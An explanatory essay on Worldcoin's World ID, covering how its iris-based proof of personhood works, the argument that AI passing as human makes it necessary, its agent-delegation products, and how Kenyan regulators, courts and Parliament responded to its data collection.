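# Worldcoin's case for telling humans from AI, and how Kenya answered it

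## What World ID is and what happened in Kenya

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency and digital identity project that lets people prove online that they are human. To get this proof, a person visits a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises and face. If they have not enrolled before, they get a World ID, a credential they can show to websites and apps without giving a name. Where the law allows, they can also get WLD, the project's cryptocurrency. The project launched on 24 July 2023 and is now called World, as Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) notes. Kenya's officials and courts dealt with it under the name Worldcoin.

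Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Max Novendstern came up with the idea for Worldcoin, according to the Worldcoin Foundation. Altman is also chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT (The Conversation). In *Introducing Worldcoin*, Blania and Altman (2023) wrote that the project might deliver "a reliable solution for distinguishing humans from AI online", global democratic processes, and an eventual route to an AI-funded basic income.

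Several companies are behind the project. Blania is chief executive of Tools for Humanity, which builds the technology and consists of a US corporation and a German limited company. The Worldcoin Foundation, in the Cayman Islands, describes itself as a steward of the protocol, the shared rules and software on which World ID runs. The respondents in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) also included World Assets Limited, of the British Virgin Islands, and Platinum De Plus, a Kenyan company that dealt with the public on the project's behalf. The split matters because Kenyan law puts its duties on particular legal persons, so one company's paperwork does not cover the others.

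### From the Orb to a website

A Worldcoin technical post describes enrolment as it worked before the system's 2024 changes. Enrolment begins when the user downloads World App on their phone. The app generates two long random numbers to serve as private keys, one for the World ID and one for a cryptocurrency wallet. Both keys exist before the Orb is used, and neither has any connection with the user's body. The app then uses the World ID key to compute an "identity commitment", a public counterpart that anyone can see without learning the key itself.

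The user then goes to an Orb. Its cameras record the face in visible light and the irises in near infrared, while software on the device checks for fraud and for signs that the user is human. Once the Orb has two sharp iris images, it computes the iris code.

The iris code is a string of ones and zeros that records the texture of the iris. The method for producing it is more than twenty years old. The software applies mathematical filters at many points of the iris, and each filter returns a complex number, which has a size and an angle (its "phase"). The software discards the size, rounds the angle to two bits, and joins all the bits together.

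Two photographs of the same eye never match exactly, because the light and the angle change, so the system counts the positions at which their codes differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110 and 10011 differ in two places, so their distance is two. The count skips any part of the iris that an eyelid covered. A small distance means that both codes almost certainly came from the same eye.

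The Orb signs the code with its own key, to show that the code came from a genuine device, and sends it to a central service. The service measures the distance between the new code and every code already on file. If any distance is below a set threshold, the service assumes the person has already enrolled and rejects them. Otherwise it adds the person's identity commitment to a public list on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share, and the World ID is ready to use. Raising the threshold makes it harder for the same person to enrol twice, but it also makes the service more likely to reject new people whose codes happen to be close to someone else's.

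Suppose a website wants to run a poll with one vote per person. It sends World App a request that includes a "context", which identifies the poll. The app replies with a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing anything else. The statement here is roughly "I hold the private key to one of the identity commitments on the list", and the website never learns which one. The app also sends a number called a nullifier, which it computes from the private key and the context. The same key and poll always produce the same nullifier, so the website can detect and reject a second vote. Another site's context produces a different nullifier, and nobody can link the two, which prevents companies from tracking one World ID across the web.

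The iris check controls who gets onto the list. Everything after that, including this last stage, depends on a key in the person's phone rather than on their iris.

### What the project keeps

In 2023, the Orb deleted users' photographs by default, and Worldcoin kept their iris codes in a database, together with the identity commitments. Users could instead opt in to "image custody", which let Worldcoin upload the photographs, store them in encrypted form and train its algorithms on them. If the iris code algorithm changed, Worldcoin could update these users' codes from the stored images, while everyone else might have to go back to an Orb. Worldcoin said that most users did not opt in, and that those who did could delete their images later. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a critical essay, complained that the project was much less open about encouraging users to opt in.

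Keeping only the iris code still leaves privacy risks. Worldcoin says nobody knows how to rebuild the original picture of an iris from its code, although it concedes that one can make a different-looking image that produces the same code. Citation Needed objected that a code unique to each person is sensitive in itself, and pointed to a question from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, about whether it might reveal sex, ethnicity or medical conditions. *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, a post on a cryptography blog, argues that a system that uses iris codes only to catch duplicates exposes its users to few direct threats, because a thief cannot spend anyone's money with a code. That argument addresses theft better than tracing, since anyone with the database and a fresh scan of a person's eye, processed in the same way, could check whether that person had enrolled.

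The project has changed these arrangements several times since. WorldDAO's *Privacy*, a copy of a chapter from the project's white paper, describes "Personal Custody", under which the Orb encrypts the images and the code, sends them to the user's phone and then deletes its copy. At that stage Worldcoin still kept an encrypted iris code on its servers permanently, even if the user asked for deletion. The Block's *Worldcoin iris codes can be deleted upon request* (2024) reported that Worldcoin dropped this policy in April 2024.

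A month later the Worldcoin Foundation announced a bigger change: it had split the iris codes into shares held by several parties and deleted the old database. In a simplified version with two parties, if the code is 1011 and a random string is 0110, one party gets the random string and the other gets 1101, which has a one wherever the code and the random string differ. Neither party can learn anything about the code from its share alone. Using a technique called secure multi-party computation, the parties can still work out together whether a new code is close to an old one without reconstructing the old one. They could reconstruct it by pooling their shares, so the protection depends on their keeping the shares separate.

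BayLDA (2025), the data protection authority for private companies in the German state of Bavaria, reprimanded the Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from the launch until 14 May 2024. It also ordered the Foundation to erase any iris codes collected up to 13 December 2024 that it still used for comparison. That date is seven months after the Foundation began splitting the codes into shares, which suggests that the regulator did not think splitting them had solved the problem. Worldcoin indicated it would appeal, according to Digital Policy Alert.

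Outside organisations now do the comparing. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, stores the anonymized data and runs the comparisons with three university partners: Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, KAIST in South Korea and a centre at Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the Foundation operates any of the machines. Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) states that the Orb holds a person's data for only seconds, and that afterwards only the user has a copy of their personal data. The second claim is true only if the shares do not count as personal data, because the system must keep something derived from each enrolled iris to recognise a second enrolment.

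### What proof of personhood is, and what it is not

World ID offers what is generally called proof of personhood, evidence that an online account belongs to a real human who has no other such account, without necessarily revealing who that human is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar term for privacy-preserving tools of this type. BayLDA (2024) similarly described World ID as proof that an actor is a unique person and not a machine.

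World ID has to establish that each holder is unique as well as human. Otherwise, one person could collect a thousand credentials and give them to a thousand bots, and every bot would pass. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many people by running many accounts. Worldcoin needs to compare irises to prevent this. If its device only had to check that a living human was present, it could delete each person's data immediately.

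Proof of personhood differs from identification, which establishes who someone is, as a passport does. A World ID carries no name, and Worldcoin does not require an email address or phone number to issue one.

Authentication establishes that a user is the same one as before, as a password does. The Worldcoin Foundation said in 2024 that its use of biometrics was neither authentication nor identification, but the project has since moved some way towards authentication. World now describes a feature called Face Auth, which uses the face images from the Orb to ensure that only the person who enrolled can use a World ID. This is a useful addition because the zero-knowledge proof shows only that somebody has the key, and people can lend, sell or lose a key.

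A World ID also does not show that a human wrote a given text. This is probably the easiest mistake to make about it, because the project so often talks about telling humans from AI. An enrolled person can paste in a chatbot's answer or let software run the account, and the proof will still be valid. The project's newer products also cover software that acts for people. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the project's tools for banks include verification of AI agents. At most, the credential shows that one enrolled human is behind an account, not how much of the account's activity is that human's own.

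### The Kenyan rules

Kenya's Data Protection Act, 2019, governs the use of personal data, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) enforces it. Most of the Kenyan dispute concerned a few of the Act's requirements.

The Act distinguishes a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a data processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Section 18 requires both to register with the ODPC before they start. Registration is not a licence; Eliud Owalo, then the minister responsible for information and communications, told Parliament that a registration certificate only shows that the ODPC knows of an entity and that the entity processes the data of people in Kenya.

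Section 31 requires a Data Protection Impact Assessment, a written study of the risks, before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Regulations from 2021 list what counts as such processing, including handling biometric data, processing data on a large scale and using innovative technology. Scanning the public's irises with an Orb meets all three descriptions.

Consent must be "express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed". Under the regulations, it is not free if a person suffers for withdrawing it, or if they are asked to consent once to several purposes that each require separate consent.

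Finally, each use of data needs a legal ground, such as consent, the need to perform a contract or obey a law, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows a use without consent if it is necessary for a proper aim and respects people's rights. The ODPC reads the regulations as allowing only one ground for each use, so a company that relies on consent cannot fall back on legitimate interest if the consent turns out to be invalid.

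### Chronology

Accounts differ on when Worldcoin began collecting data in Kenya. The Communications Authority, the telecoms regulator, told the High Court of Kenya that the project was already operating on 31 May 2021, while the rights groups that brought the case complained of collection from July 2023. The judge did not settle the date. Accounts also differ slightly on when the first inquiries began. The ODPC told the court that it discovered the collection in March 2022 and wrote to Tools for Humanity that April, whereas Owalo told Parliament that the ODPC's assessment began in May.

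| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2021 | Data collection is under way, by the Communications Authority's account |
| 19 April 2022 | The ODPC sends Tools for Humanity its first questions |
| 23 June 2022 | The ODPC tells the company to restrict its processing |
| 15 September 2022 | The ODPC registers the German company as a data controller |
| 18 April 2023 | The ODPC registers the US company as a data controller |
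| 30 May 2023 | The ODPC orders both companies to stop collecting iris and face data |
| 24 July 2023 | Worldcoin launches |
| 2 August 2023 | The government suspends Worldcoin's operations in Kenya |
| 5 September 2023 | The ODPC cancels both registrations |
| September 2023 | The ad hoc committee, a temporary National Assembly committee under Gabriel Tongoyo, reports on its inquiry |
| 5 May 2025 | The High Court rules against the project and orders it to erase Kenyans' biometric data within seven days |
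| 20 January 2026 | The ODPC gives public notice that the data is gone |

The last entry comes from Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The regulator confirmed the deletion more than eight months after the judgment, though the data may have been erased sooner.

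## The argument that AI makes World ID necessary

The July 2023 launch letter offered a way to distinguish humans from AI online, but it did not argue that anyone needed one. Worldcoin made that case elsewhere, in a post called *Humanness in the age of AI*, in its white paper and in interviews. Pieced together, the argument goes like this:

1. AI will pass as human online, so websites will not be able to catch it by looking at what an account posts or does.
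2. Websites therefore need to know that each account belongs to a unique human.
3. Documents, phone numbers, vouching by friends and face scans cannot show this worldwide while protecting privacy, but iris scans can.
4. The credential stays with the person who enrolled.

### Spotting AI by what it posts or does

Worldcoin's post described AI-generated content as almost impossible to tell from human work. Adler and colleagues made the same case more fully in 2024. They argued that AI could already write like a person, appear as one in photos and video calls, and browse websites like one. It could solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. It was also getting cheaper, so a fraudster could run many convincing accounts at once.

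They added that detecting AI text would not be enough. If someone ran thousands of fake accounts that only reposted things real people wrote, a perfect detector would find no AI-written text, but the campaign would still be deceptive.

Developments since then mostly support them. In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, reported that ordinary people now browse in ways that used to suggest a bot, such as asking software to summarise the news or buy concert tickets the moment sales open. Cloudflare expects today's detection methods to become less effective on their own.

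But a bot that fools a person in conversation may not fool a website, which can compare thousands of accounts and detect that they all register in the same way. Adler and colleagues expected such methods to catch AI agents at first and then gradually stop working. Some agents are still easy to recognise. In 2026 World cited Amazon's blocking of an agent called Muse shortly after its launch, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). An agent that isn't disguised is presumably easier to catch than a fraudster's, so this example is limited evidence that websites can detect fraud. The evidence that AI can pass as human is strong for text and images, but weaker for the behaviour of large groups of accounts.

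### Whether websites need unique humans

Cloudflare thinks websites should worry about what visitors do rather than whether they are human, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Website owners want to know whether a visitor is attacking the site, overloading it or faking clicks on its adverts, and people can do all of these things.

Its preferred tools are anonymous tokens, which do not require an iris scan. Under the Privacy Pass standard, a visitor passes a check once, receives tokens from an issuer and uses one at each later visit. No one can use the tokens to link the visits. Cloudflare has supported them since 2019, and its network now handles billions a day. It is helping to develop newer versions that would let visitors prove they had stayed within a request limit. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, proposed a system of anonymous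 limits specifically for bots, which also requires no iris scan.

A limit works only if it is hard to get a second allowance. Someone with a thousand computers may be able to pass the same check a thousand times. This might not matter much to a site that only wants to keep its servers running, but it would ruin a vote. Adler and colleagues pointed to a 2017 public consultation by the US telecoms regulator on internet rules, which received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments. Free trials and aid payments have the same weakness, as do bans that a person can escape by opening a new account. Buterin's *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) added that sites without such a credential may have to charge for access. A price high enough to deter a rich attacker may also keep out poorer users.

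So websites need to know that each user is a unique human when they count people or ration something among them. Many sites do neither. Even those that do may not need to limit each person to one account. Adler and colleagues suggested that a site could allow three. World's own products now partly reflect these different needs, with two checks that don't require a visit to an Orb. EconoTimes reported that the World ID app also offers "Proof of Presence", based on a quick phone check, and "Proof of Attributes", which uses government documents to confirm facts such as age.

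### Why irises

In an interview that OpenAI hosted in late 2023, Blania said that building a device was the last thing the founders had planned to do. They tried the alternatives first. Blania argued that government documents would not work because about 45% of people have no digital identity suitable for the purpose. Vouching systems broke down as soon as people could make money by cheating. Phone numbers don't work either because, as Adler and colleagues described, one person can get many of them.

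WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at scale*, a copy of a white paper chapter, concludes that only biometrics can meet all of Worldcoin's requirements. Worldcoin has to compare each newcomer with everyone who has ever enrolled, and Blania said that faces and fingerprints do not contain enough information for that. A face is enough to unlock a phone because the phone only has to compare its user with one stored face.

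Comparing each newcomer with everyone already enrolled requires a very low rate of false matches. Suppose N people have enrolled, and each comparison between two different people has a probability f of producing a false match. If the comparisons are independent, a newcomer has a (1 − f)^N chance of producing no false matches, and so a 1 − (1 − f)^N chance of being wrongly rejected. If 10 million people have enrolled and f is one in a million, each newcomer will produce ten false matches on average, and rejection is almost certain. If f is one in a trillion, the chance of rejection falls to about 1 in 100,000.

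WorldDAO's *Biometrics* gives single-eye error rates for three systems. One set of rates is an early, cautious estimate by Worldcoin. The others come from John Daugman, a pioneer of iris recognition, and NEC, a Japanese technology company. The table applies these rates to 10 million enrolled people. "Both eyes" means the system rejects a newcomer only if both irises match the same earlier person. The calculation assumes errors in the two eyes are independent.

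| System | False-match rate for one eye | Newcomer wrongly rejected, one eye | Newcomer wrongly rejected, both eyes | Repeat enrolment missed, both eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldcoin's early estimate | 1 in 1 million | 99.995% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Daugman | 1.1 in 10 million | 67% | 1 in 8 million | 0.03% |
| NEC | 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 1 in 1 billion | 9% |

Requiring both eyes to match squares the false-match rate, making it far lower, but it also lets a cheat enrol again if the system fails to recognise just one eye. The trade-off is clearest in NEC's figures, where almost no newcomers are rejected but about one repeat enrolment in eleven gets through.

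WorldDAO reports that the performance of Worldcoin's own algorithm roughly matched Daugman's figures. At that error rate, if all 8 billion people enrolled, the system would wrongly turn away roughly 390,000 of them. That would be a serious problem for those people, but they are a tiny share of the total. On the project's own numbers, iris scans seem accurate enough for a worldwide system.

Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so their argument does not show that the world needs a single worldwide issuer. A government could issue a credential to everybody with a tax number, without scanning anyone. If there were five issuers, nobody could get more than five credentials, which would still stop a fraudster from running thousands of accounts. People could choose an issuer they trusted, and no single organisation could shut them out of online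 life. Adler and colleagues also require that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove themselves again, and that nobody can trace a holder from site to site, even if issuers and websites work together.

Under this arrangement, a poll that allows one vote per person would have to accept only one issuer or find a way to detect people who hold several credentials. Government-backed credentials would also miss many people, since about 850 million have no official identification. Blania also did not want to depend on governments, because he worried they might attack a system this important. Adler and colleagues took no position for or against any specific design, including Worldcoin's.

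Buterin's essay weighs the same choice between methods and credits Worldcoin with better privacy than several existing rivals, including Proof of Humanity, which publishes a video of every member. Buterin worried more about the Orb itself. Users cannot check that it has no hidden backdoor, and a single dishonest or hacked manufacturer could create as many fake identities as it liked. Buterin wanted regular audits of Orbs and a way to trace each World ID to the manufacturer of the Orb that produced it, so that the project could cancel bad IDs. There were also only a few hundred Orbs at the time, too few for everyone to reach one.

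Buterin concluded that no method was ideal and suggested combining them, with biometrics enrolling the first tens of millions of people, who could then vouch for others. Blania agreed in principle but called this "a losing game", because AI agents would quickly learn to build the reputations that vouching relies on. Buterin has since become more doubtful about the basic aim. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* describes a later essay in which he argued that limiting people to one ID creates risks even when zero-knowledge proofs hide their names. He now recommends "pluralistic identity", according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the ‘best realistic solution’*.

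### Selling and renting World IDs

The iris check ensures that each person enrols only once, but not that the same person controls the World ID afterwards. Someone can even sell a World ID during enrolment, by showing the Orb a code from the buyer's phone instead of one from their own.

In May 2023, before Worldcoin had officially launched, The Block relayed reports that people in China, where Worldcoin was unavailable, were buying IDs from people scanned in Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. Worldcoin acknowledged "a few hundred instances" of people enrolling on behalf of someone else's app. The real number may have been higher, since buyers and sellers both had reason to hide the sales. More recently, ZachXBT, a pseudonymous cryptocurrency investigator, alleged a black market in verified accounts, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

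Buterin's conversations with the teams behind Worldcoin and Proof of Humanity suggested that neither was yet seeing many deepfake attacks, because paying poor people to sign up was cheaper. This complicates the argument that AI makes World ID necessary, since the easiest way to defeat the system did not require AI.

In a hypothetical online poll, 600 people vote for option A and 400 for option B. Without any checks, a supporter of B could invent 10,000 voters and win. Requiring a World ID would prevent that, but the supporter could still rent World IDs from 201 people who had not planned to vote, and B would win by 601 to 600. At an imagined price of $5 each, this would cost about $1,000. Whether that is enough to deter cheating depends on what the poll decides. It might be enough for a vote on a club's new logo, but probably not for a vote on how to spend a million dollars.

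The project and its critics have suggested several countermeasures. Buterin proposed letting people enrol again and cancel their old World ID, so that a buyer could never be sure of keeping one. This would work only if there were plenty of Orbs and sellers knew about the option and were not afraid of the buyer. WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* lists recovery, revocation and expiry among the functions World ID needs.

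Blania put more weight on the face check described earlier. He said it would prevent selling, but conceded that attackers could get around it with software that imitates a phone. Users might therefore have to go back to an Orb about once a year.

None of this does much to prevent renting. The 500 people in the example could keep their phones, pass the face check and vote as instructed. Buterin discussed voting systems that let people secretly change their vote later, so a briber couldn't be sure of getting the vote they paid for. Those systems fail if the briber has controlled the key since enrolment. Adler and colleagues also warned of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI. Limiting the number of accounts per person at each site would at least restrict how many each recruit could supply.

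### Vouching for AI agents

Many people now want AI agents to act for them online, so a system that kept AI out would be less useful than it once seemed. Blania anticipated this in 2023, when he told the OpenAI audience that World ID would cap how many agents one person could deploy.

World has since built products around that idea. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets people delegate their World ID to an agent. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, noted the irony that a company that had promised to protect humans from bots was now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity". World later expanded access to the toolkit. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* explains that a site can use it to check that an agent is acting for a verified human, and so distinguish a real customer's assistant from a network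 of bots.

According to EconoTimes, World developed the argument further in October 2026, saying that websites may block agents that cannot show a person is behind them, which would frustrate users and lose the sites business. It also argued that agents can multiply while the number of humans is finite, so sites could base limits on requests or purchases on the number of humans. World gave OpenAI's "dots" as an example of an agent but did not announce a partnership. Singal reports that World's tools for banks, launched the same month, also check that a live person is present.

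This is a better argument than the one about telling humans from AI. It works even if websites can detect every agent perfectly, because it depends only on agents being easier to copy than people. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) reported that the number of agents using one blockchain standard had grown from 337 to nearly 130,000 in under three months. That figure doesn't measure how many people were behind the agents, which is what World offers to establish.

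The proof does not show that the person approved what the agent did. Adler and colleagues pointed out that anyone suing over harm done by an agent would first have to identify its owner, which a personhood credential alone does not allow. A site could ban the owner's credential instead. People who don't need agents could also rent out their allowance, as they could rent out a vote.

World also needs many more users and websites. It reported nearly 18 million verified people in early 2026, about 0.2% of the world's population. In July its foundation raised $52 million by selling tokens, partly to expand World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

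### Basic income and "global scale alignment"

Anyone who wants to pay every person in the world a basic income needs a list without duplicates, or some people could collect thousands of payments. World ID could in principle provide that list, but the money would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a company such as OpenAI sharing some of its revenue. Blania acknowledged that "we are not solving UBI in any way or shape". A basic income would take a great deal of money, since a billion dollars a year divided among 8 billion people is 12.5 cents each.

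Meanwhile, Worldcoin was giving people its own token. Buterin saw some value in regular payments, since they would give people who had sold a World ID a reason to enrol again and cancel the sold one. But payments also attract people who have no interest in proving that they are human. Blania said the financial side of the project was what made sense to people in places like Nairobi, while proof of personhood interested people more in the United States and Europe. If he was right, the number of Kenyans who enrolled is weak evidence that they accepted the argument about AI.

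Blania and Altman also called Worldcoin "an attempt at global scale alignment" in the launch letter. In AI research, alignment usually means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The letter does not explain the phrase, but next discusses the need to share the wealth that technology will bring, so it may mean little more than giving everyone a stake in AI's success. Blania's interview suggests a more ambitious reading, in which people use World ID to take part in governing AI systems. A credential could make votes on AI governance harder to rig, but it could not make AI companies hold those votes or obey the results, and it would not affect how an AI system behaves.

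### Altman's two roles

Altman runs a company that makes AI more convincing and co-founded another that offers people proof that they are not AI. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman wants your eyeball* (2025) calls this "Creating the problem, selling the solution". Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, raised a milder version of the complaint when interviewing Blania, who replied that AI's benefits far outweighed problems such as bots on Twitter. Blania's reply may be true, but it does not address Altman's conflict of interest.

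A better reply is that Altman's motives don't affect whether the argument is correct. Other companies also build AI that can pass as human, and some release models that anyone can download and run, so the problem would remain even if OpenAI closed.

The conflict matters more in deciding whom to trust with the solution. Blania listed several ways the two companies might work together, including using World ID to verify OpenAI's users. Altman could then benefit both from the spread of AI and from the checks that websites adopt in response. But the case for proof of personhood does not require that Worldcoin provide it. The personhood credentials paper, two of whose three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, recommended having several issuers.

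## How the case was put to Kenyans and their Parliament

The founders wrote about telling humans from AI in their launch letter, but the tokens drew the crowds in Nairobi. People who let an Orb scan their irises received 25 WLD, worth about 7,700 shillings ($54.60) at the time, according to BitcoinKE's *The Government Should Disable WorldCoin Virtual Platforms and Blacklist IP Addresses*. Most Kenyan accounts round this to 7,000 shillings. To get cash, people swapped the tokens for a digital version of the US dollar and then for shillings, according to Vellum's *World Coin verdict*.

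### The queues

Local companies ran the Orbs. One of them, Sense Marketing, hired agents to find people to scan. Its chief executive, Kevin Olende, told MPs that it scanned irises "purely to verify humanity", according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Ad Hoc Committee of Inquiry into the Worldcoin*. So at least one contractor had heard that the project was about proving people were human. Olende also said that Sense Marketing was not collecting any data, because the Orb was not meant to store any, but the Orb was sending iris codes to a central service. If Sense Marketing didn't know this, it could hardly have explained it to the people being scanned.

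Most of the evidence about why people queued is second-hand, from MPs alarmed by the crowds at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre, a government-owned venue in central Nairobi. *The Hansard* of the National Assembly of Kenya (2023) records their remarks. Njeri Maina said on 2 August that most young people saw enrolling as just a scan and wondered why they shouldn't get 7,000 shillings for it. Martha Wangari argued the next day that a jobless person could not really consent. Florence Jematiah thought instead that the young people involved were "not poor" but "just curious". The Standard's *Worldcoin saga turns spotlight on Kenya's data privacy challenges* describes one person who enrolled, a retiree with a keen interest in technology.

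None of these accounts mentions anyone enrolling because of AI, which fits Blania's view that people in places like Nairobi cared more about the financial side of the project. But MPs who wanted to stop the project had little reason to look for people persuaded by the argument about AI, so some people in the queues may still have heard it.

Not everyone came for quick cash, either. Blania told MPs that "hundreds of thousands" of Kenyans had enrolled during testing, before WLD traded on any global exchange, as The Star's *Worldcoin founder* (2023) reported. They may have hoped the token would become valuable, but they were taking a chance on it until the launch gave it a market price. *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty* (2026), an academic article on the Kenyan case, finds that Worldcoin partly succeeded in using cryptocurrency as an incentive to grow fast.

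### How many people enrolled

Blania told MPs that about 350,000 Kenyans had registered by the time the government suspended the project on 2 August, according to Nation.Africa's *MPs censure CS Eliud Owalo over misleading report on Worldcoin*. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, put the number at over 600,000, which it called more than a quarter of Worldcoin's 2.2 million users. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, puts it at over 350,000 in *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, but also describes this as 25% of the global total.

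These figures are inconsistent. If Worldcoin had 2.2 million users, 350,000 Kenyans would be about 16% of them. CIPIT's percentage is correct only if the total was 1.4 million. CIPIT also places all the registrations within a week of the launch, which conflicts with Blania's evidence that hundreds of thousands of people had enrolled earlier.

Otieno (2023), in *State dysfunction to blame for WorldCoin activities, MPs told*, reported an estimate that Worldcoin had spent more than 2.4 billion shillings on inducements. That matches the lower figure, since 350,000 payments of 7,000 shillings come to 2.45 billion, but someone may have derived the estimate from that figure, so it isn't independent confirmation. Blania's figure is probably the best available because his company had the enrolment records. CoinGeek did not explain where the higher figure came from.

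### AI in the August debates

When MPs debated Worldcoin on 2, 3 and 9 August, they mentioned AI only as a danger. Gitonga Mukunji, who first asked the government for a statement, warned that AI made the biometric data riskier to hold. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader, imagined a bank turning a customer away because someone had misused their iris scan. The Deputy Speaker said AI was "not going to leave" and that Kenya needed a law to deal with it.

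Altman's other company made MPs more suspicious. Mukunji described ChatGPT as a company that paid young people to do homework online and then turned their answers into essays. ChatGPT doesn't work that way, but behind the description was a worry that Altman had found a cheap source of data in Kenya. Mukunji also said the United States had banned Worldcoin from collecting its citizens' data. In fact, according to Techweez (2023), Worldcoin had stayed out of the US market, citing regulatory uncertainty.

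Ali Raso asked ministers on 9 August whether Worldcoin was using Kenyans to gather data for AI. Worldcoin did train its algorithms on photographs from people who opted in to "image custody", but it did so to improve its iris system, not to build a chatbot. Raso's fear that the scan would supply data for AI reversed the project's argument, which presented the scan as protection against AI.

According to the National Assembly of Kenya's record, Makali Mulu asked the ministers, "What is the connection between crypto currency and the eyes?" The Speaker, Moses Wetang'ula, repeated the question, but neither minister answered it. Owalo told the House that the purpose of the exercise was still under investigation.

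Worldcoin had published its answer more than two weeks earlier, saying that the scan stopped anyone from getting a second World ID and a second share of tokens. Mulu could still have objected that this was a bad reason to scan people's eyes, but without that explanation, the scan looked like either a strange condition for free money or a cover for something else. Edward Muriu called the project "a pyramid scheme", and Joseph Makilap repeated a rumour that the scan would eventually make people blind.

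Ministers also answered questions that day about an attack on eCitizen, the government's online services portal. Attackers had flooded it with requests, making it intermittently unavailable for three days. MPs treated the attack and Worldcoin as two threats to the country's data. Nobody asked whether proof of personhood might help to defend a government website. It probably would not have helped much in this case, since a large enough flood can overwhelm a server before it checks anyone's credential. But the question could have led naturally to a discussion of which Kenyan services, if any, needed to verify that their users were human.

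The interior minister, Kithure Kindiki, was more concerned about the payment. He said "monetary inducement" had been the first red flag, and doubted that people had given informed consent. Mukunji, Muriu and the Speaker also asked reasonable questions about who had allowed the project to operate and where the data had gone. These objections would apply even if Worldcoin were right about AI.

### Blania's evidence

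Blania appeared before the ad hoc committee on 6 September 2023, the day after the ODPC cancelled his companies' registrations. CoinGeek reported that he told MPs World ID let him show the internet that he was "an actual human being" and unique, which he called "very important for many applications". According to The Star, he contrasted this with "a bot or a program" and said his team had chosen biometrics after exploring other technologies.

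This covered only part of the founders' argument. Bots and programs had been around for decades, and the argument was urgent because the founders claimed that AI would soon pass for human online. The press reports of his evidence do not mention that claim, or any Kenyan website or service that needed the credential.

Blania spent more time on economics. In The Standard's *Worldcoin building global identity network, MPs told*, he described the world's largest identity and financial network, which would give everyone access to the global economy. Thomas Scott, the chief legal officer, said the company had chosen Kenya for its internet connectivity, mobile money and widespread phone ownership. Those are good reasons to launch a digital wallet there, but they do not show that Kenyans had a particular problem with machines posing as people.

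Blania denied that the project had enticed people with money, saying it had given them tokens, which they could choose to sell. According to Vellum, the committee accepted part of this, finding that nobody had received ordinary currency. But the tokens had a market price after 24 July, so the distinction mattered less to the people queuing for them than it did legally.

On company registration, Blania argued that Kenyan law defined business as buying and selling goods, and that Tools for Humanity did neither. He said that any duty to register fell on its local partners. Olende, however, had told the committee that Sense Marketing only operated Orbs and was not Worldcoin's local representative. Peter Kaluma had already pointed MPs to section 974 of the Companies Act, which bars a foreign company from carrying on business in Kenya unless it has registered or applied to register.

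Scott told MPs that nobody, "not even Tools for Humanity", could link biometric data to a World ID. This is hard to reconcile with Worldcoin's own technical account, in which it stored iris codes with the public counterparts of people's World ID keys. Scott may have meant that nobody could trace what a person did with a World ID afterwards.

### The smart ID comparison

Blania also said he understood that Kenya's planned smart identity card would require the state to keep iris, face and fingerprint templates, more sensitive data than World ID needed. He suggested that the government adopt iris-based verification similar to Worldcoin's.

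The comparison was partly fair, since any MP who objected to all large biometric databases had reason to worry about the government's too. But many Kenyans were already worried about it. The Deputy Speaker reminded the House that they had gone to court over Huduma Namba, an earlier national identity scheme, because they did not know how the state would protect their data. Pointing to another controversial database was unlikely to reassure them. A government also has duties to its citizens, who can vote it out.

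The comparison also weakened Blania's case for Worldcoin. If Kenya was going to check people's irises for duplicates anyway, it could use the results to issue its own proof of personhood, much as Adler and colleagues suggested governments might do with tax numbers. Kenyans would then need Worldcoin only if they wanted a credential that did not depend on the state, or one that worked the same in every country. Those are serious reasons, but reports of Blania's evidence do not show him giving them to MPs.

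### What the committee concluded

The committee reported in late September 2023. The first of the nine questions it had set itself included Worldcoin's "ultimate objectives", so it could examine the argument about AI. According to Vellum, the committee noted that World ID was built on proof of personhood. Techweez's summary describes the aim as verifying individual identities, which is closer to what a passport does.

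The committee did not believe this was the main purpose. The Worldcoin Foundation had told it that the project aimed at fairer institutions and a more inclusive digital economy, but the committee concluded that the "real intention" was to decentralise the global monetary system. It considered this a threat to statehood because cryptocurrencies have no central authority behind them.

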